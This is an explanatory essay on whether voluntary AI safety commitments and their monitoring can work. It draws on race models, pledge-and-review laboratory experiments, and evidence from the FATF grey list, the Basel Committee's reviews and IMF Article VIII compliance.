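A promise to develop AI safely is deep if unsafe development is faster and the first company to finish wins most of the money. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models such a race. In each round a company plays either safe, which costs a little and moves it at speed 1, or unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed s. The first to finish takes a large prize, and companies that finish together share it. An unsafe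 winner has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned.

In the main example, s is 1.5, the race takes a safe company 100 rounds on average, and the prize is worth 10,000. The two companies also share 4 per round from sales, and playing safe costs 1 per round. The table shows a company's average earnings per round if p_r is 0.5. The figures follow from Han and colleagues' payoff formulas.

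| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company plays safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Company plays unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Like the testing game between Alder and Birch, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Individual and collective interests conflict only for some values of p_r. The prize is so large that the other payoffs hardly matter, so two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones if p_r is greater than 1 − 1/s. But companies in the model tend to copy whatever earns more, and safe play spreads reliably only if it does better than unsafe play against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires p_r to be greater than 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5, the two thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Between the thresholds, companies drift towards unsafe play even though all of them would be better off if they all played safe.

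Han and colleagues then let companies commit to safety before the race. A commitment takes effect only if both companies agree, and a rival or an outside institution may punish a company that breaks it. Some companies sign and play safe, while others refuse to sign and play unsafe, which the rules permit. The dangerous strategy is to sign and then play unsafe, because it exploits companies that play safe only with a partner that has also signed.

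Punishment slows a cheat down, for example from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the honest company only from 1 to 0.7, it stays ahead of the cheat. Companies that sign, keep their word and punish cheats then become the most common type in the lower part of the conflict zone, and unsafe play becomes rarer. But if the honest company loses as much speed as the cheat, it drops to zero and some cheats survive. Punishment by an institution has a similar effect to punishment by a rival, and reduces unsafe play in the conflict zone less when it is weaker.

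Han and colleagues do not separately discuss commitments without punishment, but their payoffs imply that cheating would spread. A company that signed and cheated would earn 76.2 against an honest partner, while two honest partners would earn 51 each, so the commitment would leave the original dilemma unchanged. Their result therefore supports commitments that companies are free to refuse but cannot break without consequences. Companies are also free to refuse the Seoul commitments, but those commitments include no punishment for a breach.

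The model shows that a sanction could work without a fine, because the penalty in it is lost speed rather than money. Such a sanction is hard to find for AI. Losing staff or access to computing power might slow a developer down, but no signatory of the Seoul commitments can impose either loss on a rival. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation instead, which would slow it only if investors, employees or suppliers reacted.

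The model also assumes that companies always recognise a rival's unsafe play, which they cannot do from outside its laboratory. A disaster in the model harms only the company that took the risk, so Han and colleagues count unsafe development as collectively better whenever the risk of disaster, p_r, is below about a third. If they also counted everyone else's losses, safe development would be collectively better at much lower levels of risk, and companies would need outside pressure over a wider range.

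### A race that ends

When developers deal with each other repeatedly, one that cheats suffers because its partners stop cooperating in later rounds. If cheating can win the race outright, there may be no later rounds in which to punish it.

With the payoffs from the earlier game between Alder and Birch (5 for cheating an honest rival, 3 if both test, 1 if neither does) and a 90 per cent chance of another round, keeping the promise is worth 30 in total. Cheating once is worth 14 if the monitor always catches it. But if Alder's early release could also end the race at once and win a prize worth 100, which neither company can win while both are testing, a chance of about 18 per cent is enough to make cheating the better choice. The monitor still catches every breach, but Alder cares less about losing Birch's cooperation because it may never need that cooperation again.

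If both companies know which round is last, cooperation can break down from the first round. Neither has a reason to test in the last round, because nothing comes after it. Both can foresee this, so threatening to stop cooperating in the last round doesn't deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Uncertainty about when the race will end prevents this collapse, provided another round remains likely enough.

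*The IAEA Solution* models technological competition between countries. In the pact it considers, the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself because both sides benefit from continuing it, but this is possible under fewer conditions when technological leadership brings very large rewards.

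AI developers' behaviour depends on whether they expect the competition to last. It may look long-term, since no release has yet ended it. But a company that believes a slightly better model will let it automate its own research and leave its rivals behind has less reason to fear what they might do next year, even if the belief is wrong.

### Knowing how strong a rival is

Monitoring might also make a race more dangerous by revealing how close it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and an upper limit µ (mu), then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster and everyone gets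 0.

A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − e if another team does, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins.

The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
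|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5, µ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When capabilities are public, the leader bases its safety level on the size of its lead. If e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, so a disaster is likely only if all the teams are weak. Risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would win them the race or cause a disaster in a race they would have won anyway.

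Publicity can also reduce the risk, as the second row shows. Armstrong and colleagues found that this happens when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. Even then, complete ignorance is at least as safe as publicity.

These results assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that assumption with one that leaves room for luck. If two countries' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

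e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of winning is 55 per cent if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In their main illustration, which has high enmity, publicity is safer until decisiveness reaches m = 6. Below that level, countries far apart in capability learn that they have little reason to compete, while countries close in capability gain less by cutting corners because a small lead does not guarantee victory. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, also suggests that telling a country it is behind will not necessarily make it reckless. If the country is only moderately hostile or not very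 capable, it avoids the risky technology until it catches up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical cases in which information about a rival intensified a race and others in which the lack of it did. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that the Soviet Union was ahead in a close race, and the Americans made their delayed satellite programme a priority. In the race to build long-range missiles, Soviet secrecy and boasting led American intelligence to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviets had 4. These cases make both effects believable, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so the cases can't show which effect is more common.

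AI's position on this scale is unclear. Money and computing power translate fairly predictably into better AI systems, which suggests high decisiveness, but a small lead in quality has not kept rivals from competing. Developers also know a good deal about one another from public releases, so a monitor would add less information than it does in the theoretical models. In both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety matter too, the race became more dangerous, because each side bears only part of the harm its own carelessness causes. This version may fit AI better, since several developers train and test powerful systems at the same time.

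### Knowing whether a rival keeps its word

In these models, the information that raises risk is about capability, meaning how close a rival is to winning. A monitor of safety promises instead reports on compliance, such as whether Birch tested its model for thirty days. Neither model includes a promise or a report on whether anyone kept it, so neither gives a direct reason to avoid compliance monitoring. The earlier arguments about punishment and reassurance give reasons to want it.

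The same document often reveals both a company's safety practices and its technical progress. Under the sixth White House commitment, companies publish a report that covers a model's abilities as well as its safety tests. When a company states that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the public learns that certain safeguards are now due, and rivals learn how far the company has got. Even announcing that testing has begun reveals that a new model exists.

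A monitor with inside access could separate them by reporting only whether Alder completed the thirty days. But nobody else could check the monitor's work, which matters if the monitor depends on Alder for access. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements.

Compliance information can also do harm if it shows that others are not complying. In the earlier reassurance example, Alder was willing to test if it thought Birch was at least two-thirds likely to test too. A truthful report that Birch has been skipping its tests could push that estimate below two-thirds, and Alder would then stop testing as well. In that case, exposing Birch's breach helps only if the reaction is strong enough to make Birch resume testing before Alder stops.

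### False accusations

So far the monitor has sometimes missed a breach, but it has never accused an honest company. Let f be the chance that it does. An honest company then faces an expected loss of f × a × L (a being the chance that the audience acts on a report, and L the resulting loss), so only the additional risk from cheating can deter it. The condition for Alder to keep its promise becomes

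(q − f) × a × L ≥ g

In the earlier example, a monitor that caught nine breaches in ten deterred Alder because the expected loss from cheating was 13.5 and the gain was 10. If the same monitor also accuses three in ten honest companies, cheating raises Alder's chance of being accused by only 0.6. Its expected loss then rises by 0.6 × 0.3 × 50 = 9, which is less than the gain, so Alder cheats.

Monitoring can also fail because customers who learn that many accusations are false will be less inclined to act on any of them. If companies break their promises in 10 releases out of 100, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of breaches will find 9 of them. If it also wrongly accuses companies over 10 per cent of the 90 honest releases, it will make 9 false accusations, which is half of its total.

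Errors are especially damaging when the punishment is permanent. Suppose two honest companies will both stop testing for good after any report of a breach. If the monitor wrongly accuses each of them in 5 per cent of rounds, a false report will end their cooperation after about ten rounds on average. Shorter punishments limit the damage, but in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues they can support only shallow promises. Companies may also protect themselves against false accusations by doing more than they promised, for example by testing for thirty-five days instead of the required thirty. The extra testing helps safety but makes signing less attractive.

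Chayes and Chayes recommend tolerating some violations, and compare treaties to speed limits, which police often enforce only against drivers who exceed them by more than about ten miles an hour. American presidents reported alleged Soviet violations of arms agreements to Congress for years without the United States making any serious move to withdraw. This tolerance protects honest parties from doubtful accusations, but it also gives dishonest ones some room to cheat. AI monitors will often face this tradeoff, because two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether a company gave "appropriate" access to outside testers.

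### Why companies may promise less

Monitoring can raise compliance without changing conduct, because companies can respond by making easier promises. In the earlier example, Alder would test for ten days even if it promised nothing. Testing for another twenty days would cost it $10 million in delayed sales. A promise of thirty days earns it goodwill worth $6 million, and a promise of ten days earns it $2 million. If it breaks its promise under monitoring, it expects to lose $13.5 million, as before. The table shows the net result of each choice in millions of dollars.

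| Alder's choice | Without a monitor | With a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Promise 30 days, test for 30 | −4 | −4 |
| Promise 30 days, test for 10 | 6 | −7.5 |
| Promise 10 days, test for 10 | 2 | 2 |

When no one monitors Alder, it promises thirty days of testing but does only ten. Under monitoring, it promises ten days and keeps that promise. Monitoring therefore raises the compliance rate from zero to 100 per cent without making Alder test for any longer.

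The outcome changes if the audience values the deeper promise more. If promising thirty days of testing earned $13 million of goodwill, Alder would make $3 million by keeping that promise under monitoring, compared with $2 million from the easy promise. It would then test for all thirty days, whereas without a monitor it would have cheated. So an audience that only punishes breaches encourages shallow commitments, and rewarding ambitious ones counteracts this.

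Similarly, Raustiala observes that states often draft international rules with a wide margin for error so that they can reliably comply. Downs and colleagues think that political leaders deliberately keep the penalties for breaking trade rules fairly low because they expect to want to break the rules when a domestic industry demands protection. One remedy Downs and colleagues consider is to admit only members that will seldom need to defect and let this smaller group set stricter rules. In AI, however, a strict agreement that left out a leading developer would leave its members competing with a company that had made no commitments.

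The same reasoning explains why a company would weaken a promise it has already made. Once Alder has promised thirty days, it can keep its word at a cost of $10 million, break it at an expected cost of $13.5 million, or rewrite it. If few people notice the change and it costs Alder only $4 million in goodwill, Alder will rewrite the promise. Better detection of breaches raises the expected cost of breaking the promise but not the cost of rewriting it. To deter rewriting, a monitor would have to keep old versions of commitments and publicise the changes, and the audience would have to treat a weakened promise almost as seriously as a broken one.

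In the model of Han and colleagues, a company that openly refuses to commit does less harm than one that signs and cheats, because its rivals know what to expect and it cannot exploit them. However, the rivals respond by choosing unsafe development themselves, so the company's honesty does not make the race any safer.

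## What do laboratory experiments on pledges and review show?

Laboratory experiments can approximate a comparison that is impossible in the field, between the same company with and without a monitor. Many groups play the same game for money, and in some groups the players also judge one another's conduct. Any difference in the results is probably due to the judging. Most of the relevant experiments imitate climate diplomacy. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own emissions target and the other countries then assess it, but there is no penalty for missing it. Diplomats call this pledge and review. The Seoul commitments are similar in that each company writes its own safety framework.

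### Grades without consequences

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, had 195 students in Magdeburg play in groups of five. Each player had 5 black poker chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red ones worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute each chip. Every chip contributed paid each of the five players €0.05. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each player lost €20. Above 50, the risk of that loss fell steadily to zero at 100. Including a starting fund of €19, each player would end with €24 if everyone contributed all their chips and €14.50 if everyone acted selfishly and kept them. But a player always gained more by keeping a red chip than by contributing it.

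Each player first proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. Players then made non-binding pledges of chips and contributed in two stages. In three of the four treatments, they also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and the group saw everyone's average grade. Depending on the treatment, the grading took place after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. Grades did not affect payoffs.

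Every group, including those without grades, could see what each player had pledged and given. The experiment therefore measures what open judgement adds to perfect monitoring, but not the effect of monitoring itself.

Review had less effect at each successive step:

- **Targets.** Without review, players proposed a target of 79 chips on average. Proposals were about 13 chips higher with grading after the pledges or at the end, and both differences were statistically significant. Grading at the midpoint had no significant effect.
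- **Pledges.** Players pledged more in all three review treatments, though the evidence was weaker (p < 0.10 for each).
- **Contributions.** Grading after the pledges or at the midpoint made no significant difference (p > 0.30). With grading at the end, groups gave 19 per cent more, or about 69 chips instead of 58, which cut the risk of the €20 loss from 84 to 62 per cent. The p-value was 0.112, meaning that if grading had no effect, a difference this large would still arise about 11 per cent of the time.

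With only nine or ten groups per treatment, this experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. Grading at the end most resembles the work of a monitor who reports breaches, because players judged final contributions against pledges only at that point. The game was already over, so any effect came from players expecting to be graded.

Pledges kept pace with the higher targets, but players contributed only about a third of a chip more for each extra chip they pledged. Higher pledges also led players to expect larger contributions from one another, and those who expected more gave more, as the reassurance mechanism predicts. After accounting for these indirect effects, Barrett and Dannenberg found no direct effect of review on contributions.

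Players noticed broken promises. In the final grading, they gave worse grades to those who had pledged more but contributed the same amount. But players who had been willing to cooperate gave less once they saw that others weren't. The six least successful groups had on average 1.66 members who gave five or fewer chips in the first stage, while the eleven most successful groups had only one such member in total.

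### Judgement and fines side by side

Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, compared judgement with fines directly. They recruited 371 people through the National University of Singapore to play online in groups of three. In each of 18 rounds, a player chose to produce between 0 and 40 units and earned 12 points for each. The chance of a disaster, which wiped out a player's earnings for the round, was

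(total production / 100)²

Selfish players would produce 25.8 units each, which would make the risk 60 per cent. The group would do best if each player produced 19.2 units, which would make the risk 33 per cent. Participants earned an average of 10.70 Singapore dollars (about US$8) for half an hour.

After three ordinary rounds, the groups played under one of six sets of rules. In four of them, players pledged a ceiling on their production for three rounds at a time, the group voted on the pledges, and each player then chose whether to join the agreement. In two of these four, members who broke their pledge automatically lost 8 points for every unit above it. Three of the six sets added peer evaluation, in which players could give reputation points to a favourite group member and take the same number from the other. The player with the most reputation points at the end had a tree planted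 in their name, so the evaluation also carried a small prize.

| Treatment | Average production | Disaster risk | Joined | Average pledge | Ambitious pledges | Pledges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 23.5 | 51% | – | – | – | – |
| No pledges, peer evaluation | 23.2 | 50% | – | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 52% | 85% | 25.4 | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges, peer evaluation | 23.5 | 51% | 89% | 25.7 | 16% | 94% |
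| Pledges, fines | 24.0 | 53% | 80% | 26.3 | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, fines, peer evaluation | 23.6 | 53% | 67% | 26.0 | 13% | 96% |

A pledge counts as ambitious here if it is below the player's average production in the first three rounds. The last three columns cover only players who joined.

Pledges, fines and peer evaluation did not significantly change production (p > 0.46 for every comparison). Fines made players more likely to keep their pledges (p = 0.045 without peer evaluation and 0.07 with it, after correcting for multiple comparisons). In their discussion, Del Ponte and colleagues also credit non-monetary penalties with better compliance, but the tests they report show this effect only for fines.

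The pledges were so easy that players could comply without producing less. In the treatment with pledges alone, the average pledge allowed 25.4 units, while players produced 23.6. When peer evaluation was added, the share of ambitious pledges fell from 33 to 16 per cent. The evidence for this drop is fragile because its p-value rises from 0.049 to 0.196 after the correction. Alder also promised less once it had a monitor.

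The reviewers took points from heavy producers but did not reward ambitious pledges, so players had little reason to promise more. In the treatment without fines, reviewers favoured unambitious pledges. Players who lost points did not produce less afterwards. Fines also failed to reduce production, because a player could avoid them by pledging little or staying out of the agreement. A financial penalty would therefore not necessarily make a voluntary commitment effective if companies remained free to choose what they promised.

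Disapproval worked slightly better in earlier experiments that Del Ponte and colleagues survey. Masclet and colleagues (2003) found that it raised contributions for a short time, while the effect of monetary punishment lasted longer. Faillo and colleagues (2020) also found a temporary rise. Dugar (2013) found that disapproval points increased contributions, and that players gave still more when they could also express approval. But Peeters and Vorsatz (2013) let players send emoticons and found no significant effect.

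### Review with a veto

Pledge and review did better at the University of Auckland, where Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, ran it with about 310 participants in pairs. Each player had 12 units. One who gave x units to a partner who gave y earned

12 − x + 0.75(x + y)

The two players earned 18 units each if both gave everything and 12 each if neither gave anything, but each unit a player gave reduced that player's own earnings by a quarter of a unit. Participants played 20 rounds with changing partners and earned NZ$23 on average.

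In the review treatments, players first pledged their contributions and then voted on the two pledges. If both accepted, the software carried the pledges out. If either refused, nobody contributed and each received a fallback payment. In one treatment the payment was always 12. In the other two it was 6 or 18 at random, and players learned their amounts either before or after pledging.

With the fixed fallback, average contributions rose from 2.6 units to 5.5 (p = 0.021) and, unlike contributions without review, did not decline over the 20 rounds. Average earnings were about 10 per cent higher in all three review treatments, and each difference was statistically significant.

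The results with random fallbacks are weaker evidence than those earnings suggest. Players contributed only 3.5 and 3.3 units, not reliably more than without review, and they could raise their earnings just by voting sensibly. Two players with fallbacks of 18 could refuse and keep 18 each, while two with fallbacks of 6 could accept and have at least 9 each, or 12 if both had pledged nothing. Even if nobody ever contributed, voting this way would bring average earnings to 13.5, about what players earned without review. Review clearly increased contributions only when the fallback was fixed.

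"Review" here means that each player can accept or refuse the pledges, which differs from its meaning in Magdeburg. Suppose one player pledges all 12 units and the partner pledges 6. If both accept, the generous player earns 13.5 and the partner 19.5. If the generous player refuses, both get 12, so refusing lowers the generous player's earnings by 1.5 and the partner's by 7.5. The veto therefore penalizes the partner, although nobody pays a fine. It also lets a player pledge everything without risk, because they can cancel the pledge by refusing if the partner offers too little.

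Players also couldn't defect, because the software carried out every pledge that both had accepted. This design can show that a veto encourages larger pledges, but not that review makes anyone keep them. The Seoul commitments include neither a veto nor automatic enforcement.

### Promises made face to face

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared promises alone, fines alone and the two together. Eight players divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that, like a fishery, returned less to everyone when the group overused it. The group would earn the most by investing 36 tokens in the resource, but theory predicted that selfish players would invest 64. Players typically earned $15 to $25.

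The table gives results for players with 25 tokens a round, as a percentage of the highest net yield the group could achieve. The results come from a later summary, Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*.

| Treatment | Yield | Yield after the cost of fining |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | 21% | – |
| One discussion | 55% | – |
| Discussion before every round | 73% | – |
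| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, fines imposed by the researchers | 85% | 67% |
| Discussion, fines adopted by vote | 93% | 90% |

Players could pay a fee to fine another player. Without discussion, they did this so often that the group ended up worse off than with no fines, because the fees and fines cost more than the extra cooperation was worth.

In the discussion treatments without fines, nobody enforced the promises, and players saw only the group's total investment. They could tell that someone had cheated but not who, so they scolded the whole group. Even so, the defection rate was 25 per cent after a single discussion and 13 per cent when players met before every round. It was 4 per cent in groups that had voted for fines, though a selection effect may explain part of the difference.

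Discussion does more than tell players what would be best for the group. When Moir simply announced the best joint strategy, behaviour changed for only one round. Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, lists the effect of face-to-face discussion among seven findings that researchers have replicated very often. Janssen, Lee and Tyson likewise report that the effects of talk and costly sanctions have been replicated in various settings. Ostrom adds that promises sent by computer produce much less cooperation. The weak pledges in Magdeburg and Singapore fit this pattern, because players made them through computers. A company's published pledge is probably more like those than like a promise made in person.

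Discussion works less well when players have more to gain by cheating. Repeated discussion raised the yield from 34 to 99 per cent of the maximum when players had 10 tokens a round, but players with 25 tokens reached only 73 per cent. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (2014) describes a similar gap and notes that most follow-up experiments have used the smaller endowments. Many of the replications therefore tested promises that players had less to gain by breaking.

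A weakly enforced fine can restrain people less than letting them talk to each other. In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom describes an experiment by Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis in which Colombian villagers who depended on local resources played a game about time spent in a forest. In five villages, players could talk but faced no rule. In five others, the researchers limited each player's forest time to the level that was best for the group, inspected with a probability of one in sixteen, and privately fined anyone found over the limit. The villagers who faced inspections took more from the forest than those who could talk.

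### Students and companies

The use of students as subjects may not be the main problem with this evidence. In a separate experiment by Cardenas, more than 200 Colombian forest users behaved much as university students had. Larger sums don't seem to change the broad patterns either. Ostrom cites an experiment in Indonesia in which players divided a sum worth three months' wages, and more than half of those proposing the split still offered the other player 40 to 50 per cent. However, that game was about sharing money, and three months' wages are tiny compared with the revenue a leading AI model can generate.

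The games also leave out most of what could hurt a company. Players were anonymous and their reputations ended with the session, so a bad grade could not make them lose a customer, an employee or a government contract. The experiments may therefore underestimate what monitoring can do. In other ways, they make monitoring look more effective by giving it advantages that monitors of AI developers lack. In Magdeburg and Singapore, everyone saw exactly what each player had done, every pledge used the same unit, and nobody was falsely accused.

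None of these games was a race that one player could win outright. The results with 10 and 25 tokens are the nearest substitute, and they suggest that unenforced promises weaken as the temptation to break them grows, but they can't show what happens when the prize is control of a market. It is also unclear whether a company feels anything like the shame a student feels when scolded. The tendency to make easy pledges, seen in Singapore, is more likely to carry over to AI, because it required only that players could choose their own promises, as developers can.

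## Did monitoring without fines work in international finance?

A bad grade had no consequences for the students in Magdeburg after the session. A critical report can do more harm to a government, because banks and investors can read it and move their money to another country. Several monitors in international finance rely on this pressure and have little or no power to fine anyone. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) checks countries' defences against money laundering. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, checks whether its members have turned its standards into law. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) tracks which countries let people pay their foreign bills freely.

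### The grey list

The FATF is a group of governments that writes common standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. With the help of regional partner bodies, it also covers countries that are not members, so a government can't avoid scrutiny by staying out. Its procedure is called mutual evaluation because officials from some countries assess others:

1. A team of foreign experts reads the country's laws and visits it. The team grades how well the laws match the FATF's forty recommendations and, separately, how well the system works in practice.
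2. The member governments discuss the report, and the FATF publishes it.
3. A country with poor enough grades usually gets about a year to fix the main faults.
4. If it does too little, the members put it on the public "grey list", with an action plan that its government has agreed to.
5. The FATF reviews its progress several times a year.
6. Once the country has carried out the plan, a team visits to confirm this, and the members take it off the list.

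Grey-listing does not formally restrict a country's payments. The FATF has a separate blacklist for the worst offenders and asks governments to protect their financial systems against those countries.

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that listing drives governments to change their policies because markets act on it. For this to work, banks and investors must trust the assessor, and the country must be competing for their money. A listing then makes foreign capital harder to get, which gives the government a reason to comply. UCLA's description of Morse's later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, adds that as foreign banks cut back their lending, the country's own banks start lobbying for new laws.

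Gray-listing does seem to reduce capital inflows. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, used machine learning to estimate the effect for the IMF and found a large, statistically significant fall. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a 2026 working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, looked for a sudden change at the moment of listing and found that inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This method guards against blaming the list for a slow decline that began years earlier, but it may understate the full effect, since banks can start to withdraw during the evaluation that precedes listing.

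Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, so one that had lost 1.3 points would still be down 0.4 to 0.8 points. The prospect of a lasting loss should make governments more eager to stay off the list, but a country already on it has less to gain from reform.

A fall in inflows does not show that governments reform because of it. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) reported results that cast doubt on this market explanation, as did some earlier research, but it was a conference paper still in progress and does not settle the matter. Governments could have other reasons to react to the list, such as embarrassment or fear of the blacklist, so listing might work even where investors barely notice it.

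Some of the grey list's pressure also comes from fines, though the listed country never pays them. Regulators can penalize banks that handle criminal money, so banks have good reason to look harder at customers in a listed country, or to drop them. A list that regulators ignored might have much less effect.

It is harder to establish whether listed countries improve in practice or mostly on paper. In its description of the book, UCLA claims "deep and significant compliance improvements". But a government can pass a law in months, and an assessor can check it by reading it. Convicting money launderers takes years, and even then it is difficult to say how much dirty money still gets through. The FATF tries to deal with this by grading practice separately and visiting a country before removing it from the list. Foreign banks can see whether a country is listed far more easily than how much laundering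 goes on there, so a government that wants their money back will do whatever gets it removed. How much the list improves practice therefore depends on how well the FATF's test for removal measures practice.

### Grading the rules for banks

The Basel Committee sets minimum standards for the capital that banks must hold to absorb losses. Its members promise to write these standards into their own law, but nobody can fine them for failing to. In 2012 the Committee began the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, in which members review one another. According to the Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments*, the programme covers 28 jurisdictions with 90 per cent of the world's banking assets, and the Committee publishes a report on each jurisdiction.

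Its best-known report is the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) on the European Union. A Canadian supervisor led the team, with experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States. The EU first assessed itself in a questionnaire. The team then compared EU law with the Basel standard and estimated how much each deviation changed, or might later change, the capital ratios of 20 large banks. It was up to the EU to show that a deviation was harmless, and it generally got no credit for being stricter than the standard elsewhere.

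| Grade | Components (of 14) | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | Capital buffers, among others |
| Largely compliant | 4 | Definition of capital, standard method for credit risk, securitisation, standard method for market risk |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | Banks' own models for credit risk |
| Non-compliant | 1 | Risk from the other party to a derivative |

The overall grade was "materially non-compliant", the second worst of four. The lowest mark came from an exemption. The Basel standard requires banks to hold extra capital in case the other party to a derivative becomes less creditworthy, which lowers the value of the contract. EU law waived this requirement for several kinds of customer.

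The programme looks effective across all members. By the time the Committee had reviewed every member, it had found more than 1,000 deviations, and members had corrected most of them during the assessments, Investment Executive reported. This is better evidence than a high compliance rate would be, because the faults existed when the reviews began and members fixed them before the grades came out.

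However, the figure counts trivial and serious deviations equally, and members would have corrected some of them without the review. For example, the EU's new banking law had taken effect only in January 2014, and EU authorities were still issuing dozens of detailed technical standards during the review. Some early findings were resolved before it ended, and it is hard to know how many of those corrections the review caused. The review also examined only the rules, not whether banks followed them.

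The EU did not act on the most serious finding. In its published reply, it accepted that the exemption departed from the standard, but said that new legislation "now appears difficult to justify" because the Committee was about to revise that part of the standard. It said guidelines due by 2018 would narrow the gap on banks' own models over time. It rejected a few other findings, including one on mortgages, as misreadings of the Basel text. In March 2017 the Basel Committee (2017) published follow-up reports on what members had done since their assessments, but each member's own authorities had supplied them. When the EU revised its bank capital law in 2024, it kept the exemption.

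Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, criticised the EU in *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* and called for the European Central Bank to act and for new laws later. The rating agency Fitch thought full compliance would help restore investors' confidence in how banks measure risk, according to The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014). But investors had little reason to punish European banks. The EU could reply that every bank in the sample remained well capitalised even after correcting for differences in the EU's definition of capital. The exemption benefited banks and their customers, the bad grade did them little harm, and foreign lenders were not going to treat the whole EU as they might treat a small country on the grey list.

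### Promising not to restrict foreign payments

Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty must let people obtain foreign currency for ordinary bills, such as payments for imports or interest on a loan. Unlike an AI company's pledge, this obligation is legally binding and permanent. Members may put off accepting it, and many have waited decades. A government short of foreign currency may be badly tempted to break the rule.

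The IMF publishes data on each country's policies. It can also stop a country from using its funds, and a breach sometimes interrupts a loan, but Simmons (2000) notes in *International Law and State Behavior* that the IMF has used these powers very sparingly. Simmons used data on 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 to examine whether they complied anyway.

Countries that had accepted Article VIII mostly complied. They restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26 per cent), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (76 per cent) for countries that had not accepted it. Much of that gap reflects differences in wealth, trade and past policy. After adjusting for such differences, Simmons estimated that acceptance lowered the probability of restrictions from 87 to 69 per cent for a country that had recently had them. The effect peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country last had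 restrictions. After six years it was almost nil, because by then hardly any countries reintroduced restrictions, whether or not they had accepted the obligation.

Simmons attributes compliance to market pressure. Countries that borrowed from the IMF were more likely to break the rule, the opposite of what we would expect if the IMF enforced it through its loans. Countries with a reputation for the rule of law, which had more to lose, were less likely to break it. Countries also broke the rule less when their neighbours kept it. Simmons argues that investors compare similar countries and forgive a breach more easily when the whole region is doing the same. If customers judge AI developers this way, a developer that skips its tests has much less to fear when its rivals skip theirs too.

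### How selection can look like success

Suppose there are 100 AI developers. Fifty are careful and test 90 per cent of their models whatever they have promised. The other fifty are careless and test 20 per cent. Forty of the careful developers and ten of the careless ones sign a pledge to test every model, but none of them changes what it does.

| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 developers, 90% tested | 10 developers, 90% tested |
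| Careless | 10 developers, 20% tested | 40 developers, 20% tested |
| All | 50 developers, 76% tested | 50 developers, 34% tested |

Signatories test 42 percentage points more than non-signatories, and this gap is entirely a selection effect. Comparing careful signatories with careful non-signatories would show this, since both groups test 90 per cent.

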